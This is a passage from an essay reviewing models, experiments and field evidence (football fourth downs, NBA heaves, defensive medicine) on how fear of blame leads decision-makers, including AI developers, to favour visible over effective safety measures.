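An extra unit of visible spending is now worth 2/√v to the decision-maker, while an extra unit of hidden spending is still worth 1/√h. These are equal when v = 4h, so the decision-maker chooses v = 8 and h = 2. Harm reduction falls to √8 + 2√2 = 5.66, a fifth less than before, and the effectiveness gap is 1.41.

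For a reward of k√v, the same steps give:

- v = 10(1 + k)² / ((1 + k)² + 4)
- S = √10 × (k + 5) / √((1 + k)² + 4)

| Reward (k) | Visible spending | Hidden spending | Harm reduction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 7.07 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 6.96 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.71 | 5.1% |
| 2 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 6.14 | 13.2% |
| 3 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 5.66 | 20.0% |
| 5 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 5.00 | 29.3% |
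| 10 | 9.7 | 0.3 | 4.24 | 40.0% |

A small reward reduces safety only slightly. With k = 0.5, visible spending rises by 80% but harm reduction falls by less than 2%, because near the best split an extra dollar of either kind of spending is almost equally useful. A large shift in a developer's spending therefore doesn't prove a large loss of safety. As the reward grows, the loss approaches 55%, the level it would reach if the developer spent everything on visible measures.

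A developer can make up for a bad split, but only with a much larger budget. With k = 3, it would need about 15.6 to reduce harm as much as it could have with a well-split budget of 10. The loss from a bad split is also smaller when the decision-maker cares more about safety. If the decision-maker valued each unit of harm reduction twice as much, a reward of 3√v would lower harm reduction by about 9% instead of 20%.

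The loss also depends on which measures work better. If visible measures instead prevented twice as much harm as hidden ones, the same reward of 3√v would reduce the harm prevented by only 3.5%.

Reputation distorts the split in this example because outsiders are assumed to reward only the harm prevented by visible measures. A private reward based on the total harm prevented, such as 3 × (√v + 2√h), would leave the best split at 2 and 8, however large the multiplier. If outsiders knew that developers were spending too much on visible measures, they might be less impressed by those measures.

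### Transparency about actions and about results

One remedy is to let outsiders see the hidden spending. Suppose they can see both amounts but cannot tell which measures work better, so they give a reward of 3√v + 3√h. The decision-maker would then maximize 4√v + 5√h, spending about 3.9 on visible measures and 6.1 on previously hidden ones. Harm reduction would be 6.91, only 2.2% below the best possible. In this example, disclosing the spending removes most of the loss even though outsiders cannot judge which measures work better.

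Disclosure can also do harm. Details of a company's security could help attackers. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, notes this familiar argument for secrecy, that a third party may misuse the information, but looks for a reason that doesn't depend on a third party. Holmström showed in 1979 that when the problem is getting someone to work hard, more information about them never hurts the person they work for. Prat shows that it can hurt when the problem is getting an expert to use what they know.

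Prat distinguishes between seeing an expert's action and seeing its consequences. In the model, an expert may be good or bad at reading the situation, and neither the expert nor the employer knows which. The expert wants to seem good, receives private information, and chooses between two actions, one of which will turn out to be right.

Prat's numerical example can be applied to computer security. A security lead must choose whether to defend against a novel attack or a routine one, which are equally likely. Half of all leads are good. A good lead's research always identifies the novel attack when it is coming, but is no better than a coin toss when the routine attack is coming. A bad lead's research is no better than a coin toss in either case.

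If leads follow their research, they will prepare for the right attack five times out of eight. But suppose that the board can see which defence the lead chose as well as which attack came. It would put the chance that the lead is good at:

- 2/3 if the lead prepared for the novel attack and it came
- 1/2 if the lead prepared for the novel attack and the routine one came
- 1/2 if the lead prepared for the routine attack and it came
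- 0 if the lead prepared for the routine attack and the novel one came

Preparing for the novel attack makes the lead look at least as good as preparing for the routine one, whichever attack comes. A lead whose research points to the routine attack will therefore ignore that research. In the best remaining outcome, all leads make the same choice regardless of their research, so they stop the attack only half the time and the board learns nothing about which leads are good.

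Now suppose that the board can see only whether the lead stopped the attack. It would put the chance that the lead is good at 3/5 after a success and 1/3 after a failure. The lead now has the best chance of looking good by following the research, because that is the best way to stop the attack. Security is therefore better when the board sees less, and the board also learns more about the lead.

Revealing the action does harm when one finding is much better evidence of ability than the other, as spotting the novel attack is here. If good leads could also recognize the routine attack at least three times out of four, they would be willing to follow their research while the board watched. The board would then benefit from seeing the action, because it would learn more about each lead's ability.

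Prat also considers cases where people only sometimes see the consequences of an action. The more often they see the consequences, the safer it is to let them see the action too, because fear of visible failure discourages experts from choosing whatever looks clever. Prat gives the example of a health reform, whose main provisions are public at once but whose effects take years to appear. Many AI safety measures are similar. Outsiders can read about a new safeguard the day it is announced, but they may wait years to learn whether it prevented anything. On Prat's account, publicity about actions is most likely to distort them in this situation.

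Two cases fit this theory, though neither tests it directly. Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, does not give citizens a right to documents about a public decision until the government has implemented it. A 1992 study by Lakonishok and colleagues suggested that American pension funds performed worse than mutual funds, even though professional investors watched the pension funds more closely. One hypothesis in the study was that this close monitoring caused the worse performance.

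Prat's results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, the expert cares only about seeming able and cannot sign a long-term contract that links pay to results. Experts who know something about their own ability are less inclined to conform, though Prat reports that the main results still hold. Most importantly, the expert in the model has no reason to skimp on the work, while an AI developer can save money by doing so. A rule that let companies keep all their safety measures secret would make skimping easier. The results support checking how well safeguards perform, and perhaps delaying the release of internal advice, more than keeping the safeguards' existence secret.

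### Formal models of AI safety incentives

Early game-theoretic work on AI was mostly about whether developers would be careful at all. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) recounts an argument from Askell and colleagues (2019) that developers with good intentions face a prisoner's dilemma if responsible development costs more than irresponsible development. Each would prefer that everyone be careful, but each gains by being less careful. The 2023 paper proposed adding signals to such models so that developers could show one another their intentions. Later models added the media, regulators and customers.

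*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models four groups of players. Developers build either a safe product or a cheaper unsafe one. Commentators, such as journalists, either investigate or guess. Users decide whether to follow the commentators' recommendations, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules properly. Over time, strategies with higher payoffs spread through each group.

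The quality of journalism can determine whether a developer gains more from a safe product or an unsafe one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer gains 10 if people use its product, that safe development costs an extra 2, and that regulators do nothing. When commentators investigate, a safe product earns 8 and an unsafe one earns 0. When they guess and are wrong 30% of the time, a safe product earns 5 on average and an unsafe one earns 3. If they are wrong half the time, a safe product earns 3 and an unsafe one earns 5. The unsafe product earns more whenever commentators are wrong more than 40% of the time.

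Commentators have their own reputations to protect, so investigating is worth the expense only if their guesses would be wrong often enough, and embarrassing enough, to matter. If no users follow their advice, they bear that expense and gain nothing. Balabanova and colleagues conclude that the media can act as a "soft" regulator, but that good governance requires attention to the costs and rewards of high-quality commentary.

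This model does not distinguish visible safety from effective safety. It assumes that a product is either safe or unsafe, and that a commentator who investigates always finds out which.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a regulator, the creator of a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company that adapts the system for a particular use. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies agree on how to share the revenue, then the creator decides how much to invest in safety and performance, and the specialist does the same. In this model, a weak minimum that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe.

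An example with invented numbers shows how. Each unit of final safety brings in revenue of 4, which the companies share equally, and a company that raises safety by x pays x². Without regulation, each company raises safety by 1, so the final level is 2 and each earns a profit of 3. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach a final level of 1.6. If the creator invests nothing, the specialist can still make a small profit by doing all the work, since it receives 3.2 and pays 2.56. The creator then receives 3.2 and pays nothing, so it earns more than before by not investing, and safety falls from 2 to 1.6. A minimum below 1.5 would change nothing, and one slightly above 2 would raise safety.

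Laufer and colleagues find that the effect occurs in a wide range of settings, and that suitable minimum safety levels for both companies can improve safety and leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part. But safety in this model is a single number that the regulator can enforce exactly, so the model covers companies that invest too little in safety but not companies that satisfy the rule with measures that only look effective.

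In Tsoy's October 2026 model, an AI provider supplies competing companies and invests in safety by collecting more data for safety training, which makes accidents less frequent. For example, a travel agency's chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking and damage the agency's reputation. The provider suffers no direct reputational loss, but it has a reason to invest because the agencies will pay more for a safer model.

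In this model, minimum safety requirements lead to more investment in safety, whether they apply to the provider or to its customers. Laufer and colleagues got a different result, which Tsoy attributes to their simpler assumptions about costs, competition and bargaining. Strict requirements still reduce profits and might drive the provider out of the market. The model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes.

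Reputation in Tsoy's model depends on actual accidents, so a company can protect it only by making its product safer. This resembles the version of the budget example in which the reward depends on total harm reduction, where the developer also has no reason to favour visible measures. Tsoy's model has one overall level of safety and does not include a choice between visible and effective measures.

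A search of the literature found no formal model of AI developers that includes this choice, though one may exist. Balabanova and colleagues' model could include it with one more option. In the numerical example above, suppose a developer could spend 1 on a conspicuous filter that does little for safety, instead of 2 on safe development. If commentators looked only for a filter, they would recommend the product, and the developer would earn 9 instead of 8. The developer would therefore choose the filter, even though every commentator had investigated.

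## Laboratory experiments on blame and on decisions made under observation

In the models above, observers judge people by what they can see, and people change their decisions as a result. Psychologists and economists have tested both assumptions in the laboratory, mostly with students. None of the experiments below concerned AI.

### Blame for bad luck

Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out, not by what the decision-maker knew at the time. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated it with stories about medical decisions. In one story, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve the man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. In one version the man recovers, and in the other he dies.

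Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 such cases on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). On average, they gave the physician's decision 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, they rated a decision 0.70 points higher when it succeeded. The true effect may be larger, because each student saw both versions and many repeated their earlier answer. Near the end, Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to affect their ratings. Seven said no, but their own ratings showed the same bias.

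The original experiment had a small sample of twenty people. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered replication with 692 online participants, again found the bias.

Readers of a medical story might suspect that the doctor knew more than the story includes, in which case a death would be some evidence of a bad decision. Baron and Hershey therefore also used gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel, such as a choice between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. Forty students rated these decisions from −30 to 30. They rated a decision to gamble about 10 points higher if the gamble won, and a decision not to gamble 5 points lower if the gamble would have won.

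These ratings had no consequences for anyone, but in *Why Blame?* (Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, 2013), participants' judgments affected how much others were paid. In the main experiment, 304 economics students played ten rounds in fixed roles. One student, the agent, chose between a sure payment and a lottery on behalf of another, the principal. The choice might be between $9 and a 25% chance of $30. Everyone then watched the throw of a four-sided die that settled the lottery, even if the agent had chosen the sure payment. Afterwards, the principal could give up to $15 of the experimenters' money to the agent and to another agent picked at random.

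Principals gave agents who chose the lottery about $12.20 when it won and $4.20 when it lost. Part of that gap might reflect the principal's own winnings. The sure payment provides a cleaner test because the principal received the same amount whatever the die showed. Principals still gave agents who chose it about $10.20 when the lottery would have lost and $8.30 when it would have won. A bad mood alone doesn't explain the lower payments, because principals gave the other agent more when they gave their own agent less.

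Principals also rewarded better choices, giving the agent about 50 cents more for each extra dollar that the chosen option was worth on average. Gurdal and colleagues ran two further versions, with 250 more students, in which principals paid the agent out of their own pockets, and blame shrank. After adjustment for the quality of the options and the principal's winnings, the penalty for a safe choice that turned out badly was $1.67 when giving the agent a dollar cost the principal nothing, $1.07 when it cost 33 cents, and $0.79 when it cost a full dollar.

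The estimates from the free version imply that, when the lottery and the sure payment are worth the same to the principal on average, an agent who cared only about pay should take the sure payment unless the lottery wins about 60% of the time or more. If the lottery wins only 25% of the time, the sure payment is worth about $2 more to the agent. Work that protects against an unlikely attack resembles a lottery that rarely wins, because in most years it produces no visible benefit to justify its cost.

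Outcome bias may even lead people to reward the worse choice. In a model by the economist Loewenfeld, this can happen when the worse option will probably pay more than the better one. In an invented example, option A pays the number rolled on a die, in dollars, and option B pays a dollar more than A, except on a six, when it pays nothing. A is better on average, at $3.50 against $3.33, but B pays more on five rolls out of six. An agent who picks A will therefore usually face a principal who would have done better with B. In Loewenfeld's experiment, agents choose between two lotteries for a principal, one of which is clearly better. This is closer than the other experiments here to the safety lead's choice between a filter and security work, since a safeguard that helps a little in most years could earn more praise than one that prevents a rare disaster. But principals in such a design can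 observe both options equally well.

### Blame when effort is visible

If people blame the unlucky because they can't tell who was careful, they should stop once they can see how careful each person was. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, tested this with 266 students at two American universities. The principal started with one winning number on a six-sided die and would receive $6 if a winning number came up. The agent started with $13 and could buy the principal up to four more winning numbers at 50 cents each. The principal saw exactly how many the agent had bought, and could then pay 25 cents for each dollar taken from the agent's earnings, up to $4.

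Principals who also saw the die before deciding took $0.67 more from unlucky agents than from lucky ones who had bought as many numbers. Buying two fewer numbers increased an agent's punishment by about the same amount. In another version, where principals had to decide before seeing the die, each number bought reduced the punishment by $0.57 instead of $0.36. Knowing about luck therefore seems to have made principals give less weight to effort, although this difference was only marginally significant.

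Misplaced punishment did some harm. A dollar of punishment led to slightly more buying in the next round when an agent had bought fewer than four numbers, but to less when the agent had bought all four.

Brownback and Kuhn tried two remedies. The first let principals avoid looking at the die until they had set the punishment. About 90% looked when it was free, and 30% paid 25 cents to look. The second gave the decision to outsiders, but 99 online workers with nothing at stake in the game punished bad luck as heavily, relative to effort, as the principals had. Another 100 guessed how many numbers each agent bought on average over the session, and guessed higher for agents whose principals had won. They apparently took luck in one round as a sign of good character. Journalists and independent graders who judge AI developers may therefore make the same mistake as injured customers.

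Gurdal and colleagues suggest that people in the laboratory judge others by results out of habit, because in ordinary life effort is usually hidden and results are some evidence of it. A University of Melbourne summary of their article, *Why Blame?*, draws the "dismal lesson" that we may sometimes have to hold people responsible for events beyond their control in order to keep them careful. Baron and Hershey also accept that a bad outcome is reasonable evidence of a bad decision when observers know little else. Outsiders know little about an AI developer's security, so they have some reason to judge it by the developer's security incidents. The experiments suggest that they would still do so after learning how good the security was.

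### Harm from acting and harm from not acting

Observers may also care whether harm came from action or inaction. Omission bias is the tendency to prefer harm from inaction to equal or smaller harm from action. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 students about a disease that kills 10 out of every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents the disease completely, but its side effects kill some children. The students named the highest death rate from side effects at which the government should make vaccination compulsory.

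Any vaccine death rate below 10 saves lives overall, but 23% of the students would accept no deaths from the vaccine, 57% set a limit between 1 and 8, and only 9% answered 9 or 10. The questionnaire then specified that the vaccine would kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway, and the share accepting a rate of 9 rose to 47%.

In a second experiment, 28 students answered similar questions about a child of their own. On average, they would accept at most about 5.5 deaths per 10,000 from the vaccine's side effects. They would accept more deaths among vaccinated children, 7.1, if the vaccine was harmless but sometimes failed to work. Some children were then described as especially vulnerable to the vaccine, with no available test to identify them. The average limit fell to 4.4, even though the overall risk was the same.

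Students in a pilot study repeatedly mentioned responsibility when giving their reasons. One wrote, "It would have been my fault if the child died from the vaccine."

The questions were hypothetical, and Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether studies of this kind involve a true omission or a true bias. Baron and Ritov, in *Reference points and omission bias*, used other hypothetical decisions and found that people always judged an act more harshly than an omission when both led to the worse of two outcomes. When both led to the better outcome, the difference shrank or reversed. Acting can therefore bring more blame than not acting if things go badly and, in some cases, more credit if they go well.

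### How decision-makers respond

People who expect unfair judgments can try to control what observers learn. In one version of Brownback and Kuhn's game, agents decided whether the principal would see the die before setting the punishment. They showed 85% of wins but only 46% of losses, and 64% were willing to pay 25 cents to show a win. Showing a win reduced the punishment by about $0.44, but hiding a loss made no clear difference, perhaps because principals who saw nothing assumed the worst. A developer whose good work isn't visible could face the same suspicion.

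The agents in that version were managing news about luck. A harder test is whether people will make a worse decision to look good, as the mechanic in Ely and Välimäki's model does. In *Is Reputation Good or Bad?*, Grosskopf and Sarin (2010) varied whether a long-term player's short-term partners could see that player's past choices. In theory, this visibility could help or harm the long-term player, but it seldom did harm and helped less than the theory predicts. Players usually put concern for other people ahead of concern for their reputation when the two conflicted.

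This is the most direct laboratory evidence against the bad reputation effect. Real people seem reluctant to treat one person worse in order to impress the next. But they might be less reluctant in a company, where the people a poor safeguard would hurt are unknown and may never be identified.

Concern for reputation had a larger effect on committees. In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes (2018) studied groups in which two voters had to agree on the colour of a jar while an observer judged how well informed they were. The 132 participants were students in Zurich, who earned an average of 47 Swiss francs for about two hours, plus 10 for turning up.

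The jar was equally likely to be red or blue. Each voter had a 25% chance of being well informed, which meant learning the true colour. Otherwise the voter saw a ball that matched the jar 55% of the time. The voters announced a colour to each other, chatted for 90 seconds and then voted. The group's decision was red if both voted for red, and blue otherwise. A voter's pay depended entirely on the observer's estimate of the chance that the voter was well informed, and the observer earned more for accurate estimates.

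If the observer sees only the group's decision, the voters should share everything they know and follow whoever knows more. They then make a mistake only when neither is well informed and their joint guess is wrong, which happens 25% of the time. If the observer can also read the discussion, a poorly informed voter has a reason to hide how little they know. Changing their mind would reveal it, because a well-informed voter never needs to. In theory, each voter therefore sticks to the colour of their own ball, which is right 66% of the time. Both are right only 44% of the time, so the group should fail to recognize a red jar in 56% of cases.

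| What the observer saw | Errors when the jar was red (predicted) | Errors when the jar was blue (predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| Group decision only | 26% (25%) | 28% (25%) |
| Decision and votes | 46% (25%) | 16% (25%) |
| Decision, votes and discussion | 51% (56%) | 16% (11%) |

Under full observation, groups wrongly rejected red about twice as often as they did in secret. Observation still changed individual behaviour less than the theory predicts. When one voter knew that the jar was red and the other had drawn a blue ball, the theory predicts that the group would always fail under full observation, but it failed 45% of the time. Fehrler and Hughes found that voters were more honest in the chat than the theory assumes, and suggest that some of them disliked lying.

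But publishing the votes while keeping the discussion private had a larger effect than predicted. In theory, voters should behave as well as they do in secret, because they can still speak freely. With a red jar, they did almost as badly as when the observer could read everything.

Observation also reduced errors when the jar was blue, because voters who stick to their own view seldom reach the unanimity needed to overturn the default. If an AI company's safety committee had to be unanimous to release a model, and its members behaved like these students, publishing their votes would lead to more needless delays and fewer dangerous releases. If they had to be unanimous to stop a release, publishing their votes would have the opposite effect.

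### When blame favours inaction and when it favours conspicuous action

The possibility of blame can discourage people from acting or prompt them to act, depending on the circumstances. The students in Ritov and Baron's study avoided acting because they might be at fault for the result, whereas the Boston police in Schneier's example shut down parts of the city because they might be blamed for ignoring a bomb.

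The most important difference is probably the decision-maker's role. Ritov and Baron note that people can show the opposite bias, towards action, when the decision-maker is in a position of responsibility, citing their earlier study with Hodes. A parent who refuses an optional vaccine can blame the disease if the child dies, but a police officer has a duty to find bombs and can't blame the bomber in the same way.

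Blame also depends on whether observers can trace harm to the precaution itself. Ritov and Baron contrast two polio vaccines. The Sabin vaccine is safer on the whole but occasionally causes polio, and courts have held its producer liable. The Salk vaccine sometimes fails to prevent polio, but when they wrote, nobody had sued its producer.

People can blame someone for inaction only if they find out what acting would have achieved. In Gurdal and colleagues' experiment, the die roll that determined the risky option's result was public, so an agent who had chosen the safe option could still look foolish. Outside the laboratory, people generally don't learn what the rejected option would have produced, though a bomb that explodes does reveal that prevention was neglected.

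An AI developer's position is closer to the police officer's than to the parent's. It built the system and chose to release it, so few outsiders would treat a missing safeguard as an innocent omission. Fear of blame should therefore push it towards conspicuous safeguards that don't visibly hurt anyone. A chatbot's refusal meets both conditions, because it looks careful and the chatbot has only declined to do something.

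Omission bias could still discourage safeguards that cause traceable harm. For example, a developer could automatically report suspicious users to the police, or shut a model down at the first sign of an attack. Either measure might prevent more harm than it caused, but a wrongly arrested user or a hospital whose software stopped working could blame the developer. The developer might then prefer a less effective filter whose mistakes nobody notices.

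### From the laboratory to a company

Agents in Brownback and Kuhn's game could lose at most $4 to a principal's anger. An executive can lose a career, and so has stronger reasons both to protect a reputation and to think carefully before making a bad decision. Gurdal and colleagues found that principals blamed agents less when they had to pay to do so. Newspaper readers and social media users can condemn a company without paying, so the version of the experiment in which blaming was free may be the better guide to public reactions.

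Most of these games were also short. Brownback and Kuhn, like Gurdal and colleagues, gave principals and agents new anonymous partners every round, so agents had no chance to build a reputation. A developer's long-standing regulators and customers might learn to discount luck, or one memorable failure might affect how they judge everything afterwards. Laboratory sessions of an hour or two can't show which is more likely.

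The students and online workers in these experiments differ from executives in experience and in how they were selected. Executives also have lawyers and colleagues, who may correct an unfair judgment or advise them to choose whatever is easiest to defend. The students knew the exact odds, which executives seldom do.

The agents in Brownback and Kuhn's game could choose how much protection to buy, but there was only one kind, and the principal always saw how much they bought. The game would be much closer to the safety lead's problem if, for the same 50 cents, an agent could buy either one winning number that the principal sees or two that the principal doesn't see. The share of agents who bought the visible number would measure how often people give up effectiveness for appearances, and a version with no punishment would show how much of that was due to fear of blame.

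## Field evidence from sport, medicine and public regulation

Records rarely show both what people chose at work and what they should have chosen. Professional sport comes close, because similar situations recur thousands of times and everyone agrees that the aim is to win. In medicine and government the best choice is less certain, but researchers can sometimes compare people who had more to fear from others' judgment with people who had less.

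### Fourth down in American football

A football team has four plays, called downs, in which to move the ball ten yards. If it is still short after three, the coach can have it kick, either by sending the ball far down the field to the opponent (a punt) or, if it is close enough, by trying for a field goal worth three points. The coach can instead "go for it" and have the team try to gain the missing yards. If that fails, the opponent gets the ball where the play ended. Punting is the usual choice, so a coach is easier to blame for a failed attempt than for a punt that turns out badly.

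Romer (2005), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, worked out which choice gave teams the better chance of winning, using 732 National Football League (NFL) games from the 1998 to 2000 seasons. He looked mainly at the first quarter, when the score and the clock matter least. Each position on the field has a value V, the number of points by which the team with the ball can expect to outscore an equally good opponent from then on:

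V = average of (P + B × V′)

P is the team's net points before the next first down or kickoff, and V′ is the value of that next situation. B is 1 if the team has the ball then and −1 if the opponent does. Since each value depends on the others, Romer estimated them all together from 11,112 situations. A first down one yard from a team's own goal line is worth −1.6 points, for example, and receiving a kickoff is worth 0.6. Coaches went for it on fourth down too rarely for him to estimate how such attempts turn out, so he used the results of 4,733 third-down plays instead.

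Suppose it is fourth down and a team is two yards from scoring a touchdown. A field goal is almost certain and is worth 2.4 points, which is three minus the 0.6 that the opponent gains by receiving the next kickoff. A touchdown is worth about 6.4 on the same reckoning. Failure is less bad than it looks, because the opponent then has the ball right in front of its own goal line, and that is worth about 1.5 points to the team that failed. If p is the chance of a touchdown, the two choices are equally good when:

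p × 6.4 + (1 − p) × 1.5 = 2.4

The team should therefore try for the touchdown if its chance is better than 18%. The actual chance was about 45%, which makes the attempt worth 3.7 points and raises the chance of winning by about three percentage points. Teams in Romer's sample were in this position nine times and kicked every time.

Over the whole field, teams' mistakes were almost all in the cautious direction. They kicked on 959 of the 1,068 fourth downs where going for it was better on average, and went for it on only 9 of the 1,604 where kicking was better.

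Romer considered several innocent explanations for the teams' caution. The value of a sure three points did not seem to explain it, since he estimated that a touchdown adds 2.4 times as much to the chance of winning as a field goal, slightly more than the points alone would suggest. Teams that were behind, and so should have welcomed risk, were still too cautious. Coaches also know things that the averages leave out, such as an injury or a strong wind, but these are unlikely to explain why teams went for it on only 7 of the 512 fourth downs in their own half where the averages favoured doing so. Romer also found no sign that a very bad play demoralizes a team.

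Some economists have disputed whether estimates like these prove that teams punted too often, but later statistical models have mostly agreed with Romer's. The estimated loss from this caution is small enough that an owner might never notice it. Romer put it at slightly more than one win every three seasons. *What was lost?*, which compared similar fourth downs on which teams made different choices, put it at about 0.4 wins per team per year.

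### Did coaches fear blame?

Romer's football data measure the gap in effectiveness but do not show why coaches accepted it. He offered two broad explanations. Coaches, owners or fans may dislike seeing the chance of winning fall after a failed gamble more than they enjoy seeing it rise after a successful one. Or coaches may want only to win but choose wrongly because they rely on experience and intuition.

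The dislike of failure would have to be strong. Take a team that needs one yard and is 35 to 40 yards from the opponent's goal line. Punting gives it about a 51% chance of winning. Going for it gives it a 53.3% chance on average, with 57% after a success and 47% after a failure. A coach who is indifferent between these choices must care roughly three times as much about lowering the chance of winning as about raising it. Fear of blame could produce that attitude, but so could an ordinary dislike of bad news.

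Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, took this approach further by inferring the attitude to risk that would make coaches' fourth-down decisions sensible. This kind of method can measure how cautious coaches are, but not why.

Comparing coaches who have more to lose personally with those who have less is a better test of the motive. *Decision-making on the hot seat and the short list* (Owens and Roach, 2018) estimated how likely college football coaches were to lose their jobs or move up to better ones. Coaches in danger of dismissal went for it on fourth down less often, and coaches in line for promotion did so more often. The coaches with the least job security were therefore more likely to make choices that reduced their team's chance of winning.

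That is what one would expect if coaches were protecting themselves. But Slade and Tolhurst (2019), in *Job Security and Risk‐Taking*, found the opposite in the NFL, where coaches with more job security took fewer risks. In their model, people with moderate security become more cautious as their jobs get safer, while people with very high or very low security behave more neutrally. Coaches who expect to be fired have little reputation left to protect, and very secure coaches don't need to protect theirs. Both results could be right, since college and professional coaches have different employers and prospects, but together they make it hard to predict from theory alone whether someone worried about their job will be more or less careful. Coaches at risk of dismissal also tend to have weak teams, for which kicking may be the better choice more often than the averages suggest.

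Some evidence also suggests that coaches' caution comes from error. Roach and Owens (2024), in *Updating Beliefs Based on Observed Performance*, found that NFL coaches respond to the results of fourth-down attempts made earlier in the same game, and respond more to failures than to successes. A coach who has just watched an attempt fail may become cautious because the failure is vivid, without considering how the press will react.

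### The move away from kicking

Romer proposed a test of whether coaches kicked because they disliked the risk or because they wrongly thought kicking was the better choice. Better data and analysis would gradually change their minds if they were mistaken, but they would go on kicking if they disliked the risk.

Coaches did change their fourth-down decisions, but slowly. *What was lost?* reports no known evidence that they changed them in response to Romer's paper, which was published in a journal in 2006. In 2013 the New York Times launched the 4th Down Bot, which published a recommendation for each fourth down in real time, and coaches at the time often chose differently. In *NFL's best fourth-down decision-makers*, the league's own analysts looked at plays on which going for it would raise a team's chance of winning by at least two percentage points. Teams went for it on 31% of those plays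 in 2017 and 53% in 2020. On fourth down with one yard to go, according to Fox Sports, teams went for it 42% of the time in 2014 and 71% in 2024.

PFF's *Identifying the NFL's most and least aggressive teams on fourth down* reports that NFL teams averaged a record 30.75 fourth-down attempts in the 2025 season, up from 16.72 ten years earlier. The season is now one game longer, but attempts per game still rose from about 1.0 to 1.8.

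Coaches' reputational incentives changed at the same time, so this may not be evidence of error, even though it looks like it by Romer's test. When nobody outside a few universities had calculated the best choice, a coach could always defend a punt. Once a newspaper was publishing the right answer within seconds, a punt could embarrass a coach, and one who went for it and failed could cite the calculation. Coaches who cared only about their reputations might therefore have moved in the same direction as coaches who were learning.

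A playoff game in January 2026 suggests how attitudes have shifted. Ben Johnson, in his first year as coach of the Chicago Bears, went for it on fourth down six times against Green Bay and succeeded twice. Two of the failures led to Green Bay touchdowns, and Chicago trailed 21–3 at half-time but came back to win. WTOP News' *NFL's wild-card weekend was full of fourth-down fun and folly* (2026) reports that Johnson said he was "never going to apologize for being aggressive". Johnson's team had won, but Dan Campbell, the coach of the Detroit Lions, had said much the same two years earlier, after two failed attempts in a championship game that his team lost by three points.

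Caution can also be the right choice. The Seattle Seahawks made the fewest attempts of any team from 2021 to 2025, and their recent choices mostly match the recommendations of PFF's model. Judging coaches by the number of attempts alone would have penalized Seattle for good decisions.

### Long shots at the buzzer in basketball

In the National Basketball Association (NBA), a player sometimes gets the ball far from the basket with a second or two left in a quarter. The only useful thing to do is throw it at the basket, which players call a heave. In the season before the league changed its rules, players attempted 640 heaves and made 25, according to CBS Sports' *Richard Jefferson denounces cowardly NBA rule change*. A successful heave scores three points, so each attempt was worth about 0.12 points on average. A miss does the team almost no harm because time is up anyway.

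A missed end-of-quarter heave used to count against an NBA player's own shooting percentage. Someone who has made 500 of 1,000 ordinary shots and then misses ten heaves drops from 50% to 49.5%. Many players avoided this by hesitating until just after the buzzer, which to spectators would look like running out of time. NBC Sports' *NBA will no longer count end-of-quarter heaves as a shot attempt* describes this habit as visible in almost every game.

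In 2025 the league began to charge these misses to the team instead of the player. The rule covers shots from at least 36 feet in the last three seconds of the first three quarters, on plays that start in a team's own half (Fox Sports, *NBA 'Heave Rule' Allows Deep End-of-Quarter Shots Without Hurting Percentages*). Nothing else about the shot changed. A made heave was still worth three points, and a miss still did the team no harm.

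Heave attempts nearly doubled, from 151 by the end of November 2024 to 294 by the end of November 2025, according to league figures that CHGO obtained. Error is an unlikely explanation for the change, because the players already knew that a heave could only help the team, and they learned nothing new about the odds from a rule about record-keeping.

Other explanations are possible. The rule received a lot of publicity, which may have prompted coaches to tell players to shoot. Heaves at the end of the fourth quarter, which the rule does not cover, might serve as a rough comparison group, though teams have other concerns by then. Some of the old reluctance was also about money more than esteem, since some contracts pay bonuses for a high shooting percentage. The stakes were also tiny, as the whole league made only four more heaves than a year earlier, worth 12 points in total. The result therefore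 shows only that people will give up a little for their personal record.

The retired player Richard Jefferson called the change cowardly, and the basketball writer Zach Lowe complained that it protected players who would not shoot. Lowe liked the old system because it exposed them and gave credit to the few, such as Stephen Curry and Nikola Jokić, who shot anyway. He has a point, because a player's willingness to take heaves was good evidence that he put the team first when they hurt his average. It reveals much less now that they don't.

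### Patients who cannot sue

Doctors who fear lawsuits may order tests that do little for the patient but would look good in court. Measuring this "defensive medicine" requires similar patients who differ in whether they can sue, and such patients are hard to find. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found them in the American military. Active-duty service members could not sue over negligent treatment at a military hospital, but their family members could, and both groups could sue over treatment at a civilian hospital.

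Service members are generally fit adults, so simply comparing them with their families would be misleading. Data from civilian hospitals, where both groups can sue, make it possible to correct for this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that care at civilian hospitals costs $9,000 for a service member and $10,000 for a family member. That 10% difference must have a cause other than the ability to sue, such as better health. If families' care costs $9,000 at military hospitals, the same 10% difference would put service members' care at $8,100. If it costs $7,700 instead, the remaining gap of about 5% is an estimate of the effect of not being able to sue.

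Patients may also choose where to get care partly based on how ill they are. Frakes and Gruber therefore used the closure of hospitals on military bases, which forced people to go elsewhere for reasons unrelated to their health.

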